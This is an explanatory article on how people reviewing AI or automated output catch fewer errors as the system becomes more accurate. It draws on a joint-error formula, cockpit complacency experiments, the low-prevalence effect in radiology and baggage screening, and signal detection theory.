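# Declining user vigilance as AI accuracy rises and errors become rare

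## What declining vigilance means and how to measure it

People who check an automated system's work tend to check less closely as the system improves, and they then miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes. Vigilance here means the sustained attention and effort a person puts into looking for errors that may or may not come. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 AI-generated summaries of insurance claims, and 100 contain an error. The reviewer finds and corrects 60, so 40 get through. A year later the system has improved, and only 10 summaries in 1,000 are wrong. The reviewer, who now expects the summaries to be right, finds 2 of the 10, so 8 get through.

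The reviewer now catches a much smaller share of errors, but the insurer's files contain far fewer errors. The share of errors people catch and the total number they miss are separate measures, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

### The joint error formula

The error rate, p, is the share of cases the AI gets wrong on its own; its accuracy, or reliability, is 1 − p. The catch rate, q, is the share of the AI's errors that the person notices and corrects. The false correction rate, r, is the share of the AI's right answers that the person overturns. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with the AI's help, and joint error is the share that are wrong.

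A final decision can go wrong in two ways: the AI erred and the person missed it, or the AI was right and the person overturned it. Adding the two gives

joint error = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r

| Case | p | q | r | Joint error | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI | 10% | 60% | 0 | 4% | 40 |
| Better AI, laxer reviewer | 1% | 20% | 0 | 0.8% | 8 |
| Early AI, excellent reviewer | 10% | 95% | 0 | 0.5% | 5 |
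| Better AI, laxer reviewer who also overturns some right answers | 1% | 20% | 1% | 1.8% | 18 |

In the insurance example, the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, but the rate of uncaught errors still drops to one-fifth of what it was. With no false corrections, a more accurate AI worsens the joint result only if the missed share, 1 − q, grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the missed share doubles, from 40% to 80%, while the error rate falls tenfold.

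The harm from inattention is limited because a reviewer can't miss more errors than the AI makes. If the error rate falls by a larger percentage than the percentage of errors the reviewer used to catch, fewer errors get through even if the reviewer stops reading altogether. After a tenfold improvement, more errors can get through than before only if the reviewer used to catch more than 90% of them. The excellent reviewer in the table did, and would go from 5 escaped errors to 8 if their catch rate fell to 20%.

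Some reviewers start far below that level. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), which *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites for comparison, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If that rate held in ordinary practice, cutting the drafts' error rate by more than a third would leave fewer errors in the messages sent, even if the physicians stopped catching any.

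False corrections can also cause a reversal, and with an accurate AI it takes very few of them. Joint error exceeds p exactly when (1 − p)r is greater than pq, that is, when the person spoils more answers than they fix. The insurance reviewer could overturn 60 of the early AI's 900 right summaries before doing more harm than good, but only two of the better AI's. If joint error is above p, people must be overturning right answers, because missing every error would only leave it at p.

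In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices in used-car listings were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right, by design, in 75% of cases. One group of 60 saw only the advice, while another group of 60 also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with an explanation. The advice-only group caught 43.8% of the AI's errors and overturned 32.2% of its right answers, which gives a joint error of 0.25 × 0.562 + 0.75 × 0.322, or 38.2%. The group that saw the separate verdicts caught fewer errors (35.4%) but also overturned fewer right answers (22.6%), for a joint error of 33.1%.

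Joint accuracy thus rose from 61.8% to 66.9% while the catch rate fell. Both groups would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every piece of advice. The AI's accuracy was the same throughout, so the experiment does not test what happens when it rises. The drop in the catch rate is also uncertain, because the differences across all four groups in the study on cases where the AI was wrong could have been due to chance.

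### What to count

A researcher who recorded only joint accuracy in the car experiment would have seen only an improvement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that ask only whether human and AI together decide more accurately than the human alone, without counting the two kinds of mistaken reliance. This is a serious limitation when the AI is highly accurate, because its rare errors barely affect the average. With an error rate p of 1% and no false corrections, joint accuracy differs by only one percentage point between users who catch every error and users who catch none.

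How often people follow the AI is no better a measure of vigilance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes an AI that is right two thirds of the time and users who follow it two thirds of the time. Joint accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they reject only right ones.

Questionnaires about trust have a similar defect. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue from a review of 22 studies that a person may trust and follow a system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. They distinguish over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). The rate of over-reliance is 1 − q, and the rate of under-reliance is r. The field has not agreed on a standard metric, so figures for "reliance" from different studies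 are often not comparable.

A finer way to count reliance errors is to record each person's answer before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as switching from a right answer after wrong advice, and excessive self-reliance as keeping a wrong answer after right advice. This isolates the influence of the advice, but it also requires people to work through every case on their own first. People tend to stop making that effort in ordinary use, so the method suits studies of persuasion better than studies of vigilance.

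Even a correctly measured fall in the catch rate can have more than one cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out a signal from noise. The number of errors a reviewer reports depends on how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence they want before objecting. A reviewer who wants more evidence overturns fewer answers, both wrong and right, so q and r fall together. The gap between q and r closes when a reviewer stops looking and can no longer tell wrong answers from right ones. In the car experiment the gap hardly changed (11.6 percentage points with the bare advice, 12.8 with the fuller display), and Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller display made people readier to agree but no better or worse at spotting errors.

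Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had earlier applied the same theory to an operator and an automatic alarm together. Designers usually tune an alarm for the best balance of detections and false alarms when it works alone. In Sorkin and Woods's analysis, that setting does not give the best performance for the pair, which depends heavily on how the operator monitors. For the same reason, the joint accuracy of a user and an AI needs to be measured separately from the AI's own accuracy.

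Estimating q requires someone to know where the errors are, and it is hard when errors are rare. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 50% to 70%. If they catch 2 of 10, it is about 3% to 56%. Experimenters plant errors to get a large enough sample, but this makes errors more common than in normal use, which may change how hard people look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends having an independent auditor inspect finished work produced with and without AI, without being told which is which. Such an audit measures the joint error directly, but it can measure the catch rate only if the auditor also sees the original drafts.

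### What an error costs

The formula weights every wrong decision equally, but in practice some do much more harm than others. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses community health workers who consult a chatbot. A worker who rejects a right answer falls back on training, peers and supervisors, so the chatbot has at worst added nothing. A worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. For such a service q matters more than r, and a design that lowers both could do harm even as it raises joint accuracy. In the insurance example, 8 errors are better than 40 only if each of the 8 does less than five times as much harm as each of the 40.

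The number of errors also depends on the number of cases, so it can rise even as each review becomes more reliable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a hypothetical review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to prepare, while better screening halves its error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by half.

Checking takes time, which should be counted alongside the errors that escape. Lijo proposes reporting a break-even handling time for an escaped error. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

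### Complacency and justified reliance

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means following a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the two overlap, that attention plays a central part in each, and that experts show them as well as novices. Checking little because errors are rare and missing them does little harm is justified reliance, and neither term applies to it. It can look like complacency to an observer because the catch rate is low in both cases.

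Telling them apart requires a standard for how much checking a task deserves. Lijo derives one from search theory. Suppose a reviewer needs on average 5 minutes to find an error when there is one and 10 minutes to repair it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is not worth the time once the error rate is below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a reviewer who wants to minimize total expected time checks just long enough that about 0.85% of outputs still go out wrong, whatever the AI's error rate. That means catching about 92% of errors when the AI's error rate is 10%, and about 15% when it is 1%.

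By those numbers, the insurance reviewer was complacent in the first year, when the catch rate was 60%, but not in the second, when it was 20%. But that judgment depends on the stakes. If an escaped error wastes 6,000 minutes, the right catch rate at p = 1% goes back up to about 92%, and 20% is a serious lapse.

The exact figures also depend on an assumption about how the chance of finding an error grows with time spent. Under other assumptions, the share of escaped errors no longer stays constant. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often a person in a flight simulation should look at an automated task while doing others, and finds that the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. Looking less at a reliable machine is therefore a fault under this model, though it may be sensible under Lijo's.

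Justified reliance also requires knowing the error rate, which unchecked results don't establish even if they appear good. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a given threshold, the number of cases audited must be roughly 3 divided by the threshold, with no errors found. For the 0.85% threshold, Lijo puts the number at 352.

### Bainbridge and the ironies of automation

The concern predates modern AI. Its best-known statement is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on industrial process control, with examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People do this badly because of automation itself. Manual skills and knowledge of the plant fade without use, so an experienced operator who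 has spent months monitoring may no longer be proficient when an emergency comes, and emergencies are likely to need more skill than usual. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge cited laboratory work showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that an employer installs the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly.

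She also considered an often-suggested remedy for lapses of attention, making the events that operators watch for more frequent. She thought it would be a mistake to do this by having the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She mentioned a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer only added to the work.

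Much of this applies to people who review AI outputs, but the half-hour limit does not transfer directly, because a reviewer with a stack of summaries has something to read and decide on every minute, unlike an operator watching a steady dial. Bainbridge made a more relevant claim, that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She gave no experimental evidence for it, but psychologists began to supply some in the early 1990s using cockpit simulations.

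## Attention: how people monitor machines that seldom fail

The best-known cockpit simulation gives a person three jobs at once, each in its own window on a computer screen. The person steers a drifting target back to the centre with a joystick, pumps fuel between tanks to hold a set level, and watches four engine gauges for readings that stray out of range. Software can take over any of these jobs. In studies of complacency, it usually takes over the gauges, and the person has to step in only when it fails to correct a bad reading.

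The target moves constantly, so people almost always find something to correct when they look at it. They almost never find anything wrong with the automated gauges, and checking them takes time away from the other two jobs. Over time, they check the gauges less often, or look without taking much in. A failure that shows for only a few seconds can then begin and end between two checks. Unless someone tells them afterwards, they never learn that they missed it, and the gauges seem to have needed no attention.

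### Competing tasks

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether the three jobs compete. Twenty-four young adults worked in 10-minute blocks, doing all three jobs by hand in some blocks and leaving one to the software in others. When the software handled tracking or fuel, people reacted faster to stray gauge readings. They also caught more of them, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance and shrank with practice.

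The researchers also added small irregularities to whichever task the software was doing and asked people to report them after the block. People reported 50% of the irregularities in automated tracking, 40% in automated gauge monitoring and 25% in automated fuel management. They were reporting from memory, so they may have noticed more than they reported.

Distraction is also prominent in reports from real flights. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 incidents reported to a US aviation safety database between 1986 and 1992. The most common lapse in situation awareness (a crew's knowledge of what the aircraft and its surroundings are doing) was a failure to monitor. Crews most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them. Over-reliance on automation, which the analysts counted separately, was a less frequent reason. Gawron's example is the 1972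 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were busy with a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. Incident reports cover only flights on which something went wrong, so they can't show how often distracted crews monitor well.

### The vigilance decrement

Attention can also fail when nothing competes for it. People detect less the longer they monitor something, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Research on it goes back to the Second World War, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how well radar operators picked up faint signals over time. Later researchers found the decrement in people watching for computer intrusions, operating partly automated trains and supervising industrial processes. Some psychologists think that monitoring uses up a limited supply of mental effort, while others think that monotony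 lets the mind wander. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that people cannot sustain perfect attention, even in theory.

The vigilance decrement and competition between tasks are two explanations for poor monitoring, and they lead to different predictions. If time on task is the cause, people should detect a smaller share of errors as a session goes on, whatever the machine's record and even when they have nothing else to do. If competing tasks are the cause, people should monitor well once those tasks are gone.

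### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the study psychologists cite most often on this subject. It reports two experiments with 40 people in all, each of whom completed four 30-minute sessions. In the first experiment, people did tracking and fuel tasks by hand while software monitored the gauges. In the second, they only had to watch the automated gauges.

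The team had explained the reasoning behind the three-job experiment in its earlier 1992 report. The psychologist Ellen Langer had proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that every later encounter of the same kind confirms that view. She called this premature cognitive commitment. The team reasoned that a machine with constant performance would encourage such a view, while one with varying performance would not. They expected the two groups to perform equally well at first and then diverge.

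Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every 10-minute block. For some of the 24 participants, the software corrected 14 of the 16 (87.5% reliability) and left 2 for the person. For others, it corrected 9 (56.25%) and left 7. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels every 10 minutes. When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the gauge reset within 4 seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had 10 seconds to press the right key before the gauge reset itself.

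In the first 10-minute block, the difference between constant and variable reliability could have been due to chance. In each of the 11 later blocks, people with variable reliability caught significantly more failures. Their catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. The 1993 paper puts the start of the effect at about 20 minutes. In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the team switched off the automatic correction, leaving people to deal with all 16 malfunctions in each block. The constant-reliability group improved but never matched the other group.

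These results fit competition between tasks much better than a simple vigilance decrement, because time on task was the same for everyone and the variable-reliability group improved as it went on. When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other two tasks, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was or whether its reliability varied. A person whose only job is to check an AI's output is closer to this second experiment than to the first, which better resembles checking between phone calls.

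The experiment does not prove that people monitor highly reliable machines badly, though it is often cited as proof. Its comparison of the constant and variable groups isolates only the effect of constant reliability, because the software's average reliability over a session was the same for both groups. That average was about 72%, since each group had equal shares of 87.5% and 56.25%. The team was surprised to find no significant difference between people who had constant high reliability and people who had constant low reliability.

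That null result is weak evidence. The 24 people were split across four schedules, about six to each, and those with the more reliable software had only two failures to catch in each block, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. But if the catch rates were equal, the people with the more reliable software missed two failures for every seven that the others missed. Greater reliability would then have left far fewer faults uncorrected without reducing vigilance.

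The constant-reliability group was no better than the variable-reliability group at tracking the target or managing the fuel. It should have been better at one or the other if its members had moved their attention from the gauges to those tasks, so this result also fits poorly with the attention account. But a few extra glances at the gauges may take too little time to noticeably affect a tracking score.

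Some people may also be inattentive in general. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues (2001) in which 40 students did the same three jobs, with the gauges automated, in two 40-minute sessions. The students first filled in a questionnaire that measures potential for complacency by asking how much they trust and rely on everyday machines such as cash dispensers. Those who scored above the median did worse at both monitoring the gauges and tracking, which they did by hand, so they do not seem to have neglected the gauges in order to track better. High scorers were also more prone to boredom and reported more everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The correlation between complacency scores and lapses was 0.71, which is very high for two questionnaires.

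### Higher reliability and single failures

Later experiments did find that the level of reliability matters. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 non-pilots a similar flight simulation in which the automation had low, moderate or high reliability. High, unchanging reliability made people worse at detecting malfunctions, and their workload felt lighter at the end than at the beginning. A repeat of the 1993 experiment with 24 new participants had a similar result. The group with a constant 87.5% reliability caught fewer failures than every other group, including the one with a constant 56.25%, which did about as well as the groups with variable reliability. The repeat followed the published procedure as closely as possible, so the difference from the original result may be due to chance or to a detail missing from the published description.

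Parasuraman and colleagues suggested in the 1992 report that complacency could limit performance after a total breakdown even if the automation had been 99% to 100% reliable. But they tested nothing above 87.5%, and a machine that fails one time in eight is a poor stand-in for one that hardly ever fails. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer, using automation that failed only once. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late in a session than when it came early, as the vigilance decrement would predict.

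Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several automated displays for failures. Automation as reliable as real systems severely impaired their monitoring. People also monitored worse as they gained experience with the system, and worse on displays that took more thought to read. The studies were part of Bailey's doctoral research, and Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, ranks display complexity among the most important influences on monitoring. On the more demanding displays, monitoring kept getting worse as people gained experience. Complexity matters when applying these cockpit results to written work, because a paragraph takes more thought to check than a dial.

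In both studies, trust rose with reliability, and monitoring got worse as trust rose. Trust may make people monitor less, but poor monitoring can also keep trust high, because someone who misses a machine's failures has no reason to trust it less.

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two mistakes, one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the missed target, while 67% caught the false alarm. Trust rose among people who had not noticed the failures and fell among those who had.

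With 73 people, the share who catch the target the system missed could plausibly be between about a quarter and a little under a half. The study shows that people catch few such failures, but because everyone watched the same near-perfect system, it doesn't show that they would have caught more with a worse one. The system also failed only once in 40 minutes, and people can miss an event because it is rare, even when they are looking.

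False alarms are probably easier to catch because they put something on the screen to check. When automation misses a target, the screen looks the same as when there is no target. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, found the same asymmetry with much less reliable automation. Their 96 participants failed to notice the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, and caught fewer failures when the workload was high.

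That experiment mainly tested how people divide their attention between displays of unequal quality. Each participant watched three side by side, which were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at all three about equally throughout, and they caught a similar share of the failures on each. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default trust or distrust a set of automated displays as a whole. The worst display fails six times as often as the best, so someone who catches the same share of failures on each will miss about six times as many on the worst.

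The experiment suggests that people adjust their checking to the general quality of the tools around them, and that a person who works with one excellent tool and two mediocre ones may check all three alike. It doesn't show that reliability has no effect on vigilance, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. Everyone saw the same mix of displays, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the whole set improved.

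### Experts and practice

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Its severity depends on the person, the situation and the machine, which affect one another over time. In the experiments above, the relevant factors might be the person's proneness to boredom, the number of other tasks, and the machine's reliability or constancy.

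Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias, which other psychologists had treated as a mental shortcut in decision-making, also depends on attention. Their reason was that people who accept a wrong recommendation have often not looked at the information that would contradict it. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes see contradictory information and discount it.

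The review also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which is consistent with its presence in experts. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either, and it affected teams as well as individuals. The flight simulations suggest why practice helps so little. People with constant reliability had two hours of it, and most of what they practised was leaving the gauges alone. The participants in Bailey and Scerbo got worse with experience. (The exception is the group whose software kept changing, which is why some researchers have proposed varying reliability on purpose.)

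Professional pilots have shown similar behaviour on a much simpler task. Gawron reports an experiment by Victor Riley in which people sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting a drifting marker's position. They could hand the sorting over to an automated system. When the system began to fail, a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure. However, the task required none of their flying expertise.

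### The optimal-sampling objection

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to how psychologists had been measuring complacency. A person can't watch several things all the time, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures. A missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the person looked at the automated task less often than an optimal monitor would have. Most of the experiments had recorded what people missed but not where they looked.

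In the flight simulation, each fault stayed on the gauge for 10 seconds. Someone who recognised every fault on sight would catch them all by glancing at the gauges every 10 seconds, half by glancing every 20 seconds, and a third by glancing every 30 seconds. A catch rate of 50% could therefore come from a steady, alert person who had decided that one glance every 20 seconds was enough. Whether that was a good decision depends on how much a missed fault matters compared with a drifting target or an empty tank.

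The instructions in the 1992 report make the judgment harder still, because a participant who rarely looked at the gauges was partly following them. During training, the researchers asked people to give equal attention to all three jobs. Once the software had taken over the gauges, they told people to focus on the tracking and fuel jobs, but also to catch any malfunction the software missed.

The repeat of the 1993 experiment partly addressed the objection by recording gaze 30 times a second with an eye tracker. The original team had only watched participants' eyes informally on video, and had noticed no major difference between the groups. In the repeat, people with constant high reliability left longer intervals between looks at the gauges than any other group. Across all participants, those who left longer intervals tended to have lower catch rates, with a correlation of −0.57.

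The intervals in the constant high-reliability group lengthened during the first half hour, then shortened until they were close to those of the other groups, which is not what growing complacency would predict. The group's catch rate did not recover in the same way. These participants did not rate the automation as more trustworthy than others did, although with so few people the test could easily have missed a difference. They also tended to have the least confidence in their own monitoring, perhaps because they knew that the software sometimes failed and suspected that they were missing the failures.

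*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplied the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. It assigns a penalty to each pattern of looking, so researchers can compare what people did with the pattern that has the lowest penalty. In earlier data, the model gave people with constant, highly reliable automation higher penalties than the others, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. The paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor performance.

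This is a good argument against the idea that people gradually became complacent during a two-hour experiment. It is less convincing against complacency of any kind, because these people did monitor worse than the others by the model's own standard. If a more reliable machine justifies fewer looks, as Lijo's calculation implies, some of that difference was not a mistake.

Sibley and colleagues also recorded the gaze of people using their near-perfect system. People who caught the failures looked at the centre feed for longer and more often. Those who caught the false alarm also scanned in a more complex pattern during the two minutes around it. Active scanning may help people notice a failure, but the two minutes include time after the failure appeared, and people look around more once they have noticed something odd. Neither finding shows how often an optimal monitor would have looked.

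### Looking without objecting

Eye tracking can show that someone looked at a failure, but they may still decide that what they saw isn't worth reporting. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied that decision in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, using a task where people had to check every verdict from an automated aid. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the aid, which was initially right either 75% or 90% of the time. After a training phase, its reliability stayed the same or silently dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points. Over the next 100 screens, participants pressed a button marked "Failure" if they thought the aid had become less reliable overall.

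After 100 screens, an aid that started at 75% had to lose about 2.5 points before a typical participant was as likely as not to have reported a failure. An aid that started at 90% had to lose about 4.6. In the first 60 screens there was no reliable difference between the two. The curves that Tan and colleagues fitted to the data also give the chance that a typical participant would have pressed the button by the end:

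| Drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People with the better aid were slower to report a small decline, but they raised far fewer false alarms when nothing had changed. At a 5-point drop, the gap between their rates of true and false reports was 46 percentage points, compared with 37 for people with the worse aid. They could tell a worsening aid from a stable one at least as well as the others, but wanted more evidence before reporting a decline.

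They have this advantage partly because a 5-point drop in accuracy raises the better aid's error rate by half, from 10% to 15%, but the worse aid's by only a fifth, from 25% to 30%. Unlike most people who rely on an automated system, the participants also knew that a decline might come and had a button for reporting it.

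## Rare errors: why people who are still looking miss them

People who look carefully at every item still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, so for someone checking an AI's output, it is the AI's error rate, p.

Complacency can't explain the effect, because participants in the experiments that established it had no automation to trust and no second task to distract them. Each picture also stayed on the screen until the participant answered, whereas the targets in studies of the vigilance decrement appear only briefly.

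### Searching for rare targets

In a 2005 study, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. The participants had no professional training in searching. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that such experiments need a great many pictures to include even a few rare targets, and busy radiologists can't spare the time.

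Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 young adults and three levels of prevalence. Before each set of pictures, they told participants how common the tools would be. They also asked them to treat the tools as dangerous items and to resist slipping into an automatic "no". Half the participants had no way to change an answer once they had given it:

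| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 50 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 19 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 6 |

The share of tools missed tripled, while the number missed fell to about an eighth.

The other ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. They ended up missing only 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Before their corrections, they had missed about as many as the first group. So in many of the misses, people had seen the tool but pressed the usual key before they could stop themselves.

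Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity may not be a general cause of missed targets. Their participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and is unlikely to make the same kind of slip.

### Radiologists and baggage screeners

Radiologists missed rare targets too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Half of these mammograms showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of all cases. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the cancers.

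Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, seven were found by all six, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The two readings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that no patient would come back for tests because of what they reported, which could have made them readier to call a doubtful shadow abnormal. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a motivated radiologist also wants to avoid alarming healthy women. A cleaner test is hardly possible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% prevalence would require them to read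 thousands of normal mammograms.

Wolfe suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. This estimate is rough because it is based on 50 cancers and on the assumption that prevalence explains the whole gap between clinic and laboratory.

Wolfe reports similar effects among cytologists reading cervical smears and among newly trained airport screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners examined X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected a larger share of them in that set, and were still doing better in the fifth, when threats were rare again.

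Some kinds of target can also be much rarer than the overall prevalence suggests. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. But if players missed them mainly because they were rare, a reviewer could be good at catching an AI's usual mistakes and still miss most of its unusual ones.

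### How much evidence to demand

Signal detection theory separates two things that affect how often people miss errors. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how bad an output has to look before the person objects.

Suppose a number can express how wrong each output looks to a checker. The number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for correct outputs and on d′ for wrong ones. With d′ = 2 the curves overlap, so some correct outputs look worse than some wrong ones, and no criterion for flagging outputs can catch every error without raising false alarms.

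A checker who wants to make as many right decisions as possible should object whenever an output is more likely to be wrong than right, given how it looks. The best criterion is then

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. For d′ = 2 this gives:

| AI's error rate | Best criterion | Errors missed | False alarms, as a share of right outputs | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
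| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 159 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% | 70 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 9.5 |

The checker's eyesight, effort and honesty are the same in every row. As errors become rarer, the miss rate rises from 16% to 90%, while wrong decisions fall from about 16% of all decisions to 1%.

At an error rate of 1%, right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. Outputs with an impression of 2.5 look worse than the typical error, yet about five in six of them are right, so a checker who objected to them would usually be mistaken. Even with the best criterion, the checker would make only slightly fewer wrong decisions than the 10 per 1,000 that the AI would make by itself.

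The effect is smaller when errors are easy to see. A checker with d′ = 4 would miss about 2%, 7% and 20% of errors at the same three error rates. This may be why *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices. The paper gives the relative ease of the task as one possible explanation.

Fleck and Mitroff's results fit the theory closely. The average miss and false alarm rates in their first group imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 at all three levels of prevalence, so only the criterion appears to have changed. The criterion was also stricter than accuracy required. When 2% of pictures contained tools, participants missed 31% of the tools, but with the most accurate criterion for that sensitivity they would have missed about 20%. These figures are approximate because they come from group averages.

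### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Evans and colleagues think that the usual response to rarity is sensible in most of life. Someone who sees a strange light in the sky is right to doubt that it is a flying saucer. The same caution can be harmful in cancer screening, where a missed tumour matters far more than an unnecessary second look.

If a missed error does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(kp)] / d′. With d′ = 2 and k = 10:

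| AI's error rate | Best criterion | Errors missed | False alarms, as a share of right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.15 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 10% | 0.95 | 15% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% |

The catch rate should still fall as the AI improves, from 98% to 85% to 44%, so a manager who saw only that decline might discipline a checker who was doing the right thing. But at an error rate of 1%, the checker should catch 44% of errors, even though catching only 10% would maximise accuracy.

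A false alarm counts here as one unit of harm and a missed error as ten. At an error rate of 10%, the best criterion leads to about 300 units of harm per 1,000 outputs, while a criterion that treats both mistakes as equally harmful leads to 555. At an error rate of 1%, the figures are 72 and 91, compared with 100 if nobody checks. Treating the mistakes as equally harmful therefore loses most of the benefit of checking at the lower error rate, although the more accurate AI still causes much less harm overall.

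The less harmful policy can also reduce joint accuracy even while it reduces total harm. At an error rate of 1%, it lets through about 6 errors per 1,000 outputs and raises about 16 false alarms. If each false alarm overturns a right answer, about 21 decisions per 1,000 are wrong, about twice as many as if the AI had worked alone. If a false alarm only prompts a second look, it takes some time but needn't lead to a wrong decision.

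People respond to the stakes, but perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal, but that prevalence affected their search more than reward did when the two conflicted. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that motivation also helps.

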